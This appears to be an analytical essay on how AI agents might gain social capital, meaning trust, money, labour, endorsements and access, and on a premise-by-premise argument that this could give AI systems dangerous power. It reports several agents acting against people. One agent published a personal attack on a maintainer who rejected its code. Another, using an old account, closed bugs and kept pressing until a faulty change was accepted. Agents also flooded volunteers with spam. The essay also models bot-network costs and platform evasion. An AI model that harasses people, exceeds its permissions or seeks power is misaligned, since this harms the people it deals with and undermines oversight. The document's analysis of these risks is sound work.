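
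Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that the persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. The Reddit experiment is a partial exception because its posters were ordinary users who did not know about the research, but they had gone to a forum where people ask strangers to change their minds.

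These results make it less likely that an agent could reshape someone's politics through months of subtle remarks. They are less reassuring about an agent that befriends people and then asks for things openly. A friend can bring up a subject without seeming odd, and people often hear a friend out when they would ignore a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, but their participants talked only to strangers. Velez and colleagues had people use a chatbot for eight weeks, which is not the same as regarding it as a friend.

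### Attention as a gift

Listening to someone takes time, and telling them something personal involves a risk, so both can work as gifts. A woman who has listened to a colleague's troubles for an hour can reasonably expect him to listen to hers, and someone who hears a secret often feels they should share one in return. An AI agent can listen at any hour and make up any number of secrets to share.

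The WhatsApp study fits this idea quite well. One participant called the AI "a very good listener" and said it made him feel understood. Gressel and colleagues report that the AI constantly sought meaningful conversation, and that participants sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. They returned its attention, and nearly half of them then complied with its request.

However, the researchers measured trust, messages and installations, not whether anyone felt indebted. People may have installed the app because they liked the AI or thought its recommendations were good. The human partners also listened and talked about themselves, so the study did not compare a partner who gave attention with one who gave none. Reciprocity is therefore only a reasonable guess about why people complied.

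The persuasion experiments show less sign of reciprocity. In 71% of the policy conversations with humans, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study in which attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Listening well may help an agent get a favour without making it more persuasive.

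The donation experiment is harder to interpret. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, which might mean that they donated to repay its kindness. But they also rated it higher on everything else, including the strength of its arguments, and the researchers suspect that people who felt convinced rated it highly on every measure. The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve, and that explanation may have been enough to persuade people.

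As with a "like", the value of attention also depends on how much time or effort people think the giver spent. One participant in the WhatsApp study pictured the AI as a programmer who was lonely at home and wrote to her between work projects. She thought he was giving up time for her, so his messages would have seemed more generous than they were.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI should therefore make its attention seem less of a gift, but it may do much less to weaken the AI's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, and participants in a study by Velez and colleagues changed their minds after talking to what they knew was a chatbot.

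## When relationships become usable resources

People can like an account, trust it and even take its advice without ever giving it anything it can use. Four questions help to judge whether its relationships amount to social capital:

1. Conversion: can the relationship produce something of value, such as money, information or work?
2. Durability: does it last if the account stops tending it?
3. Transfer: can another persona or agent take it over?
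4. Ownership: does the benefit belong to the agent or to its operator?

Only the first test determines whether social capital exists, while the other three measure how useful it is and to whom. Most human friendships fail the transfer test because they can't be sold, but they are still the standard example of social capital.

Some cases pass one test and fail another. The aNobii bot got a few people to add contacts it suggested, which is a conversion of sorts, but hardly anyone wrote to it once it stopped visiting. By contrast, the 10,000 karma points that the Zurich researchers' accounts earned on Reddit need little upkeep and pass to anyone who takes over the accounts, but they are worth something only if they make people more willing to help.

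Relationships are much easier to transfer online than in person, because an account's friends know only a persona, which anyone with the password can adopt. The blogger aphyr notes that people have built successful businesses creating and selling plausible social media accounts.

One way to settle who owns a benefit is to ask who would get their way if the agent and the operator disagreed over it. An operator can usually switch off the agent, change the password or empty the wallet, so the benefit belongs to the operator unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

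### Private information

When Facebook users accepted a bot's friend request, the bot could see whatever those users showed to their friends. Boshmaf and colleagues compared how many people's details were visible before and after their eight-week experiment:

| Detail | Bots' friends, before | Bots' friends, after | Friends of those friends, before | Friends of those friends, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
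| Email address | 2.4% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Birth date | 3.5% | 72.4% | 4.5% | 53.8% |
| Phone number | 0.9% | 21.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Postal address | 0.9% | 19.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The small increases on the right matter more than they seem to, because the bots' 3,055 friends had nearly 1.1 million other friends. An extra 1.5% of that larger group is about 16,000 email addresses, compared with roughly 2,100 from the people who had accepted a bot. Most of the addresses therefore came from people who had never dealt with a bot but had trusted a friend who accepted one.

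On average, each bot collected about 175 new pieces of information a day. More than half were birth dates, and only about three were email addresses. Boshmaf and colleagues say such details have monetary value for spammers and fraudsters, but they did not sell any, so the experiment doesn't show what the details would sell for. They report that black-market sellers were asking up to $29 for a socialbot. A buyer who paid $29 for a bot that did as well as theirs would have spent about 16 cents per email address and also received thousands of birth dates.

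Information does very well on the durability and transfer tests. Someone who later unfriends the bot can't take back a phone number it has already copied, and the operator can pass a file of numbers to anyone. Ownership is also clear, since the bots sent everything they collected to a central program that the researchers ran. But once the operator has the file, the relationship no longer matters, and the social capital has become an ordinary commodity. Reciprocity also played little part in getting the information, because people's privacy settings revealed most of it without their deciding to tell the bot anything.

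### Money

Agents that openly identify as AI have raised money for charity. In the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, several agents each have their own computer and pursue a shared goal while the public watches online. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the first four agents worked about two hours a day for 30 days and raised $2,000.

For the project's first anniversary in 2026, the agents appealed for $5,000 for Doctors Without Borders. AI Village's (2026) donation page showed $505 at one point. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, written earlier in the campaign, the agent Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) counted 12 human donors, who had given about $27 each. It also wrote that the project's human administrators had restricted unsolicited outreach, so the total is a poor guide to what the agents could have raised without that restriction.

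Donors may have cared about the charity, or wanted to encourage an interesting experiment, without feeling any tie to the agents. The money went straight to Doctors Without Borders, so the agents gained at most the goodwill of a dozen people who might give again.

A commercial fundraiser did far better. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes an AI avatar, made by Givzey, that sends donors videos by text and email and identifies itself as AI. By Givzey's figures, it raised $2 million across 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025, an average of $40,000 each. That total presumably includes gifts from donors who would have given anyway.

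The avatar had a big advantage over the AI Village because it wrote on behalf of institutions such as William & Mary, a university whose graduates already have a reason to care about it. Like the cloned Facebook profiles, the avatar drew on relationships that other people had built. That would also explain why admitting to being an AI did so little harm, since donors only had to trust the university.

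### Agents that ask for themselves

In September 2026, agents on a platform called iLands began emailing journalists, lawyers and academics to ask for money or paid work. Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness and welfare at New York University, received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or offered to work for pay.

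These agents come closer than the others to owning what they earn, because the money pays for the computing they run on. In a statement reproduced by Smith (2026), the founder, Kaixin Tang, explained that agents spend tokens whenever they think or act, and that 1,000 tokens cost about $1. The average agent spends 230 tokens a day, or about 23 cents. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", a pause from which it can recover.

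Tang told Sebo that a review had found no human orchestration behind the emails. Even if that is right, people had set up the agents, and the company had designed a system in which the agents needed income. The platform's rules could push an agent toward writing to Sebo without anyone telling it to.

The agents seem to have earned very little. Several emailed journalists offering a story about how badly agents were doing, one with "almost nobody's buying" in the subject line. Tang said only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in Deep Rest, but many agents may not have run out of tokens yet. New agents started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, enough for about 13 to 43 days at the average rate, and the company was also covering much of the cost.

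In some of the emails, the agent did a favour before making a request, much as Regan's accomplice did with his bottle of Coke. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes one from an agent that had found a myth repeated on Ernie Smith's website. It corrected the mistake, then offered to do similar research for a fee. Smith received more than a dozen pitches in three days, typically for around $25. He found them offensive, partly because he is a freelance writer and the agents were offering to do his job.

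Something similar happened at the AI Village in December 2025, when its agents performed unrequested "acts of kindness" for well-known open-source programmers. Willison (2026) called these time-wasting spam. Recipients who were pleased had less reason to write about it, so we can't tell how common the annoyance was. Both cases fit Shaw's suggestion that a favour creates no debt if the giver would have done it for anybody. They also suggest that a favour nobody asked for can feel like a chore.

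### Labour

Open-source software is a good place to look for people working on an agent's behalf. Anyone can read a project's code and propose a change, known as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide whether to accept it. A pull request offers them free work, but checking it takes their time. If the code is bad, they spend that time without getting useful work in return.

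Agents have obtained a lot of this labour. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that autonomous agents were flooding maintainers with poor reports of security flaws. The maintainers read them because a real flaw could be serious, not because they owed the senders anything. In Putnam's terms, the maintainers were practising generalised reciprocity, which the agents were depleting.

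Some open source projects are already becoming less open to outside contributors. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the reasons maintainers give for rejecting AI-generated changes, including software that fails to build and missing evidence of testing. Some projects accept AI-written code only if a human writes the description, some refuse it from first-time contributors, and one bans it entirely. GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, now lets maintainers restrict pull requests (proposed code changes) to existing collaborators (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). When maintainers use this restriction, it excludes human newcomers as well as agents.

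Agents may also get people to do physical work. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* includes a toolkit for organising park clean-ups, based partly on an event the AI Village held in Devoe Park. That event needed people to pick up litter, so volunteer turnout would be a useful measure of what the agents could get people to do.

### Endorsements

An accepted pull request also works as a public endorsement. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency" because GitHub displays them on a programmer's profile and recruiters look at them. Neil, who maintains an open-source project, suspects that many people now use AI to produce contributions so that they get this credit on their own profiles.

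An agent with its own profile can also earn credit. The security company Socket described an agent called Kai Gritun that contributed to well-known projects while advertising paid help with OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. Socket called this "reputation farming", though human reviewers had accepted the changes and Socket agreed that they improved the software. The agent earned its endorsements by doing real favours, as an honest newcomer would, so the danger depends on how its operator later uses that reputation.

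Another agent, MJ Rathbun, got much less. Its operator set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific software. When Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected its code, the agent published a long personal attack on him. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account, which includes a statement from the anonymous operator. The operator claimed to have sent mostly five- to ten-word replies and not to have seen the attack before it appeared.

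Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The attack made the agent famous, and within two hours of the story spreading, somebody had created a cryptocurrency named after it. Shambaugh thought outsiders had probably created the coin. If so, any profit from the agent's fame went to people with no connection to the agent.

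Operators can also fabricate endorsements instead of getting them from other people. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, describes a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT in 2023. The accounts replied to and retweeted one another while promoting suspicious cryptocurrency sites. One operator's bots can't give each other anything the operator lacks, so they have no social capital among themselves, and their replies and retweets are useful only if they persuade outsiders.

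### Access: the XZ Utils case

The most valuable resource in any of these cases was permission to change shared software, which a human persona obtained. XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reports that an attacker using the name "Jia Tan" spent more than two years as a diligent and effective contributor to the project.

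By May 2022 Lasse Collin, who founded XZ Utils, had accepted four of Tan's changes and thanked Tan in the project's records. On 19 May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anybody was still maintaining the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow. He said Tan had been helping him and "might have a bigger role in the future", because his own resources were too limited.

Cox records another complaint on 27 May, when someone called Jigar Kumar objected that a change had waited for over a month. On 7 June Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." The security site Securelist counts Tan, Ens and Kumar as three identities that pressed Collin to hand over the project.

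Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could then add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). The attacker used this access to hide a backdoor in XZ Utils. It would have let them run any command without logging in on several widely used versions of Linux.

It is hard to say how much of this was reciprocity. Collin had good reason to be grateful, but his emails are mostly about not having enough time. Tan offered needed help, and the complaints made the need look urgent. Giving more responsibility to someone who helps is sensible delegation as well as a way to repay them, and any overworked maintainer might have done the same.

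Tan's access passes all four tests. It was very valuable, and it lasted without repeated favours. It belonged to an account, so anyone with Tan's credentials could have used it, and whoever controlled the persona got the benefit. In the earlier formula, p × v, v was so large that Tan needed only one contact. Five thousand people who follow back out of habit could not have given the attacker anything as valuable.

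Limiting who can submit changes might not prevent another such attack. Chiang points out that the malicious XZ release came from an account the project already trusted, and argues that projects need more code reviewers and better control over permissions.

### An agent with an old account

In 2026, an agent came closer to this kind of access at Fedora, a project that produces a version of Linux. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) describes how the agent reassigned dozens of bug reports and closed others with unhelpful comments. It also proposed a faulty change to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. When the maintainer objected, the agent replied with one generated justification after another until the maintainer gave in and accepted the change.

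The agent therefore seems to have gained more from people's exhaustion than from their gratitude. It also benefited from using the account of a volunteer who had reported or discussed bugs since at least 2016. The account had permission to reassign and close bugs.

It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* describes the account as hijacked, which is what its owner told Fedora. Adam Williamson, the developer who discovered the agent, was less sure because the owner's new GitHub account was an hour old and his recent emails did not sound like his earlier ones. Nobody has established who ran the agent or why.

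The volunteer's reputation transferred easily but did not last long. Williamson raised the alarm on 27 May, about seven weeks after the first suspicious activity on 7 April, and an administrator then removed the account's privileges. Williamson found nothing plainly malicious, but Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, warned that the early stages of an attack like the one on XZ could look very similar.

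### How much did the agents do themselves?

| Case | Human direction | Did people know it was AI? | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village appeals | Staff ran the project and restricted outreach | Yes | About $2,000, then at least $505, for charity |
| Givzey's avatar | Institutions used it to contact donors | Yes | $2 million for 50 institutions |
| iLands agents | Users set them up; the founder denies orchestration | Yes | Apparently very little |
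| MJ Rathbun | The operator claims to have given little guidance | Yes | Notoriety |
| Fedora account | Unknown | Not at first | Reviewers' time and some accepted changes |

The second column is the weakest, because it relies heavily on what operators say about themselves. An operator may exaggerate an agent's independence to avoid blame or make the story more exciting. This can badly mislead people. For example, agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, appeared to found a religion and declare their hostility to humanity, and newspapers around the world reported it.

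In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much humans were involved. The software behind most of the agents woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also averages four hours but scores about 1.3.

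Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human influence. None of the six famous episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four started with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one resulted from the platform's design, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

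Li was able to check the method after a security failure took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and people had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, well above their usual share, as expected if people were watching them closely.

Timing is still an imperfect guide to human involvement. An agent that runs every four hours but posts only when something matches its instructions would post irregularly with no human involved, while a perfectly regular agent may be following detailed human instructions. The 54.8% is therefore not a count of humans posing as agents, though it is a good reason to doubt dramatic claims about what agents did on their own.

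A few accounts can also create the impression of a movement. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's data. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) looked at posts from April and May in which agents made strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as what rights they are owed. Two accounts wrote 44% of these posts. Cha and Kim could not confirm that every account on the site belonged to an AI.

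Autonomous agents on Moltbook almost never commented back when another agent commented on their posts. Li puts the rate of reciprocity at 23 times lower than in human social networks. An agent that depends on returned favours would therefore have to get them from people.

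## How fast could an agent gain social capital? A worked estimate

Suppose an operator wants 10,000 ties, and then a favour from as many of those people as possible. The Facebook and aNobii experiments provide rough numbers for both parts of the plan. A simple model needs seven symbols:

- N, the number of bots;
- r, the number of requests each bot sends;
- a, the acceptance rate;
- L, the number of ties lost because the platform blocks a bot or a contact lapses;
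- T, the number of ties the operator ends up with;
- c, compliance, the share of those contacts who do what the bot asks;
- A, the number of useful actions.

The model is then

T = N × r × a − L

A = T × c

Compliance corresponds to p in the earlier formula for social capital. Multiplying A by v, the value of one action, gives the result in money.

On Facebook, 102 bots sent 8,570 friend requests in eight weeks, and people accepted 3,055 of them (35.6%). That is about 84 requests and 30 new contacts per bot. At the same rates, an operator who lost no contacts would need about 28,000 requests and 334 bots to gain 10,000 contacts in eight weeks. If 6% of those contacts then did something small for a bot, as on aNobii, the operator would get 600 useful actions.

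The bots could have gone much faster. Boshmaf and colleagues limited each one to 25 requests a day to avoid triggering Facebook's CAPTCHAs. At that pace, a bot could send 84 requests in less than four days. The bots were idle for much of the eight weeks, partly because the researchers paused them to fix bugs and analyse data. A bot that sent 25 requests every day for eight weeks would have sent 1,400, and about 20 such bots could have made 10,000 ties if Facebook had not blocked them and people had kept accepting at the same rate.

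With 334 bots, no single persona becomes prominent. Each has about 30 friends, so none gets the credential that a large following provides.

### Why the rates can't simply be multiplied

The 600 actions are only an illustration. The multiplication requires c to be the compliance rate among people who have accepted a request from this kind of bot, but the aNobii rate comes from book lovers whom a bot asked to add a contact. Adding a contact takes almost no effort, and few operators want only that.

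People who accept strangers may also differ from everyone else. Suppose half of a site's users are collectors, who do a bot a favour 1% of the time, and the other half do so 20% of the time. A study of ordinary users would find 10.5% compliance, which implies 1,050 favours from 10,000 contacts. But if 9,000 of the 10,000 people who accept are collectors, the operator gets 90 favours from them and 200 from the rest, for a total of 290, so the estimate is more than three times too high.

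The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because people who accept a request may be unusually obliging. About half of the people who accepted a request from one of Bilge's Facebook profiles later clicked on that profile's suspicious link.

The result depends heavily on which study c comes from. Under 2% of aNobii members added a contact the bot had picked at random, which would mean about 175 actions from 10,000 ties. In the WhatsApp study of romance-baiting, 46% of participants installed the app the AI recommended after it had talked to each of them for a week, which would mean 4,600 actions.

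Combining the lowest acceptance rate with the lowest compliance gives about 3 actions per 1,000 requests, while combining the highest average rates gives about 270. This 80-fold range makes the estimate of little use as a forecast, but it shows that an operator should worry more about compliance than about collecting ties.

### How much could be chance

Even within one study, luck can have a large effect on the results when the sample is small. Gressel and colleagues had 22 participants and report the app installations only as percentages. Counts of 10 for the AI and 4 for the human fit those percentages as well as any.

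If those counts are right, the 95% confidence intervals are 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. For an AI that contacted 10,000 people like these participants, that interval corresponds to between 2,700 and 6,500 installations.

The overlap between the two intervals does not show that the partners did equally well. The same 22 people dealt with both partners, so the comparison depends on those who installed an app for only one of them. People who would install any app, or none, widen each interval but do not show which partner was more persuasive.

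The gap between the partners is 6 people out of 22, or 27 percentage points. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is 9 to 46 points. If nobody installed both, the interval is −4 to 59 points, which includes zero. The published percentages fit either case.

They also leave out the 10 people who withdrew. An operator would count them as lost contacts. If none of them would have installed anything, compliance with the AI falls from 45% to 31% (10 of 32).

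The Facebook sample is much larger, at 8,570 requests, but the requests weren't independent. Each bot sent many of them, and some bots were far more successful than others. About a tenth of the bots made between 60 and 80 friends each, at least twice the average. The margin of error on the acceptance rate is therefore wider than the roughly ±1 percentage point that independent requests would give.

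Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per bot and ρ measures how similar responses to the same bot are. With m = 84 and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the variance is about five times as large and the margin of error grows to 2.3 points. The disagreement over how many people accepted in the second stage matters about as much, since the lower count would make the overall rate 33.8%.

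None of this changes the estimate much, as the number of requests stays between about 26,000 and 30,000. But a confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling Facebook users in 2011, and both the users and the site would be different for an operator today.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how many requests and bots it would take to reach 10,000 ties if one assumption changes and everything else stays as it was on Facebook. Figures are rounded to two significant digits.

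| Assumption | Requests | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| As on Facebook in 2011 | 28,000 | 330 |
| Each bot sends 25 requests every day | 28,000 | 20 |
| All recipients are strangers (19.3% accept) | 52,000 | 620 |
| All recipients are friends of friends (59.1% accept) | 17,000 | 200 |
| The platform blocks 20 bots in 102 | 35,000 | 420 |
| The platform blocks 14 bots in 15 | 420,000 | 5,000 |
| Acceptance falls to a tenth | 280,000 | 3,300 |

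An agent that approaches friends of friends needs two-thirds fewer requests than one that approaches strangers. Part of this advantage comes from the kind of people friends of friends are, rather than from the mutual friend. If having a mutual friend raised strangers' acceptance rate by only 35%, as in Mosleh and colleagues' experiment on X, the agent would need 38,000 requests to form 10,000 ties. An operator who can choose whom to approach benefits from both effects.

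The rows on blocking assume that each blocked bot had an average number of friends and that the operator loses all of those friends. The higher blocking rate comes from a pilot in which Facebook blocked 93% of 15 profiles. Those bots had not befriended one another first and did not post status updates, and Boshmaf and colleagues think these two habits made the later bots look more human.

Losing 20 of 102 bots in eight weeks is about 0.4% a day. At that rate, 24% would last a year.

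Some contacts stop answering even if the bot survives. If an operator gains g ties a month and loses a fraction λ of the total each month, the total levels off at g/λ. The 334 bots gain about 5,000 ties a month, so their total would level off at about 50,000 if 10% lapse each month, or about 10,000 if half do. Nobody has measured λ for a bot's friends, though messages to the aNobii bot nearly stopped as soon as its visits did.

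**Cost.** Conversation costs little unless the model is expensive. The agent in the WhatsApp study wrote messages of 10 to 30 words and, for each reply, reread its instructions, summaries of previous days and recent messages. Suppose an agent sends one person 20 replies a day for a week, reading 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writing 50 for each reply. At an assumed $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the week costs about 46 cents per person, or $4,600 for 10,000 people. With a model ten times as expensive, the total would be $46,000.

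The cost of a favour is the cost of a conversation divided by c, the share of people who comply. At the lower price, a favour costs about $1 if 46% of people comply and $7.60 if 6% do. Paying that much would be poor value for a "like" but very good value for a bank transfer.

Accounts may cost more than conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a social media or dating profile. At that price, documents for 334 bots would cost $23,000 to $33,000. If a platform blocked 14 of every 15 bots, getting 334 through would cost at least $350,000.

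Their interviews with people from scam compounds also suggest that criminals had not fully automated the work by 2025. All 34 people they asked about AI said the compounds used ChatGPT daily, but insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model to run the conversations. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money. In one division of about 300, 87% of the staff made first contact or built trust, so automation could replace most of the labour and still leave the most valuable step to a few specialists.

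One program can hold 10,000 conversations at once, but each requires a person's attention. Participants in the WhatsApp study were asked to spend 15 minutes a day with each partner. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would take 2,500 hours of human attention a day. Someone who gives an hour a day to online friends has time for four such conversations, however many agents contact them.

People who accept bots as friends may have less attention to spare than most. The Facebook bots' friends had about 355 other friends each, while the average user had about 130. Because they added friends so readily, they probably also forgot the bot more easily.

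### What platforms catch

Facebook now relies much less on user reports to find fake accounts. In 2011, it blocked the 20 socialbots because users had reported them. Meta, Facebook's owner, told a UK parliamentary committee that it took action against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and that its systems found 99.9% of them before any user reported them (Meta, 2026).

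The 99.9% is a share of only the fake accounts that Meta caught, so it isn't the chance that a fake account will be caught. If Meta caught 1,000 accounts, one of them after a user's report, and missed another 1,000, the figure would still be 99.9%.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company often detects fake accounts within minutes of creation. Its count of fake accounts includes personal profiles made for businesses and pets but excludes blocked registration attempts. Most of the counted accounts probably never befriended anyone, so the total is weak evidence of how long a careful socialbot would last.

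The number of fakes still in use is more informative. In a report on its European practices, Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. At 5%, there are 50 million fake accounts for every billion daily users.

Surviving for a few months does not guarantee an audience, though. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian network that used fake personas, such as political scientists, and other accounts to amplify them. It began targeting English speakers in the summer of 2025, and Meta removed it in the last quarter of that year, before it had built a real following. Meta chose which cases to describe, so more successful networks may have gone unnoticed.

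Platforms could block more accounts, but they would also block more real people. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its Facebook enforcement at around 91% in mid-2026, which implies that roughly 9% of its actions were mistakes, though this figure isn't specific to fake accounts. A gentler approach is to warn people before they accept a request. According to BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts*, Facebook is introducing alerts about suspicious friend requests, which should lower *a* for bots that trigger them.

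### What people notice

People are getting worse at recognising AI-written text as models improve. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 3,824 people. They read short stories about things like irony and deception, along with pairs of answers to questions about the stories. In each pair, one answer came from a person and the other from a model, and participants had to pick either the human's or the AI's.

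The researchers measured performance with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the AI's answer from the human's. When people looked for the AI's answer, d′ was 1.36 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and 0.77 with its successor, GPT-5. When they looked for the human's, it was 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5. At a d′ of 0.27, an unbiased judge would be right 55% to 58% of the time, depending on how d′ is scaled. Both models are now out of date, so people may do even worse with the latest ones.

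GPT-5 itself was much better at the task, with a d′ of about 2. It relied on clues such as dense punctuation, which suggested AI, and typing errors, which suggested a person. But an agent can easily disguise these clues, as the one in the WhatsApp study did when it used lighter punctuation and added small mistakes. GPT-5's success with unedited answers is therefore weak evidence that software could spot an agent that tries to pass for human.

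On a social network, people can also look at what an account does. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a private network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions without setting off an automatic detector. Participants could earn a bonus for identifying bots accurately, but nobody told them whether their reports were right.

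Participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots, and they didn't get better at spotting them over the five days. They also accused many real people. Of the 30 accounts reported exactly once, 14 were bots and 16 were human. Only 86 of the human participants were active, and the paper's accuracy figures are consistent only if the researchers calculated them from the 80 bots and those 86 people. In that case, participants reported 31 of the 86 people (36%) at least once, compared with 42 of the 80 bots (53%).

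Bots were far more common in that experiment than on Facebook. If people flagged accounts at the same rates on a site where 5% were fake, then of every 1,000 accounts they would flag about 26 bots and 342 humans. Only 7% of the flagged accounts would be bots. Real users would probably make fewer accusations without a bonus, but the example shows why a platform can't just remove every account users find suspicious. Several reports are better evidence than one. In the experiment, six of the seven accounts with four reports were bots.

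Suspicion may not fall on new accounts, the ones an operator most needs to protect. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) examined more than a million checks that people made with Botometer, a public tool that estimates whether a Twitter account is automated. The typical account was almost four years old when someone first checked it, compared with two years for accounts in general. Only 4.4% were 30 days old or younger, about half the share among accounts in general. Suspicion rose during crises on the platform, most sharply during Elon Musk's dispute with Twitter over bots in 2022.

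People also tended to check accounts with more followers, no doubt partly because they saw those accounts more often. A new bot might therefore escape notice until it starts gaining followers. The data end in June 2023, so they cover few of the language-model accounts that people encounter today.

People can become warier of bots without getting better at spotting them. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants first guessed that 31.9% of social media accounts were bots. After trying to tell bots from humans, they raised their guess to 37.8% and felt less confident that they could spot one. Their confidence hardly predicted their accuracy. The experiments had no control group, so answering the same questions twice may explain some of the change.

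If people trust strangers less but can't tell which ones are bots, bots and honest newcomers both lose connections. The last row of the table shows the effect of a severe loss of trust, based on the drop in replies between the Christmas card experiments, from 20% of strangers in the 1970s to 2% in 2016. A tenfold fall in acceptance would make each tie cost ten times as much, which might make a marketing scheme unprofitable but not a fraud that needs only one rich victim.

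### Loyalty, costly help and competition

Researchers can use experiments like these to estimate how people first respond to a request that takes almost no effort to grant. They can send thousands of requests, vary one feature at random and count how many people accept. The 2011 acceptance rates need updating, but the method still works.

Lasting loyalty is much harder to measure. The Facebook experiment counted who accepted a bot's friend request but didn't test whether they would still answer it a year later. Gressel and colleagues ended their study after seven days to limit the risk of emotional attachment. A one-week study can't show whether an agent would keep 10,000 friends or have to find 10,000 new acquaintances every month.

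Small favours are also a poor guide to large ones. Suppose two agents each persuade 46% of their 10,000 contacts to install a free app. If one in 100 of the first agent's contacts would also lend it $100, but only one in 10,000 of the second's would, the first could raise $10,000 and the second $100. Researchers can't easily test large favours by asking participants for their savings.

The effect of competition between operators is almost unknown, because most experiments released one team's bots among people who were getting few similar requests. The 2011 Twitter contest had three rival teams, but no comparison group that met only one of them. If 100 operators each wanted 10,000 ties, together they would have to send at least 2.8 million requests, many to the same well-connected people. Each operator's requests would make those people a little warier of all the others. But an operator who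 sent fewer requests would gain fewer ties, while the benefit of people being less wary would be shared among all the operators, so they would probably all keep sending.

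## The argument that social capital could give an AI system power, premise by premise

The operators in these estimates want friends for human reasons, such as money or votes. A further worry is that an AI system might gather contacts for ends of its own and gain power that nobody meant it to have. That argument has five premises:

1. Social capital helps with a wide range of goals.
2. AI agents can gain it cheaply and at scale.
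3. Some agents would seek it unprompted.
4. Their gains would survive detection, disclosure and correction.
5. Together, those gains could amount to dangerous power.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The 80% figure is invented to illustrate how someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

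The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made a broader argument of this kind, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates as six claims about the world by 2070: (1) it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) agents that want what people intend will be much harder to build than misaligned agents that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The argument about social capital covers only one route to power and has a weaker conclusion, since power can be dangerous without threatening the whole species.

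### Friends help with most goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats social skill as a possible route to power in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the system could use to win support, get people to do what it wants and escape human control. The others are improving its own intelligence, planning, hacking, inventing technology and earning money.

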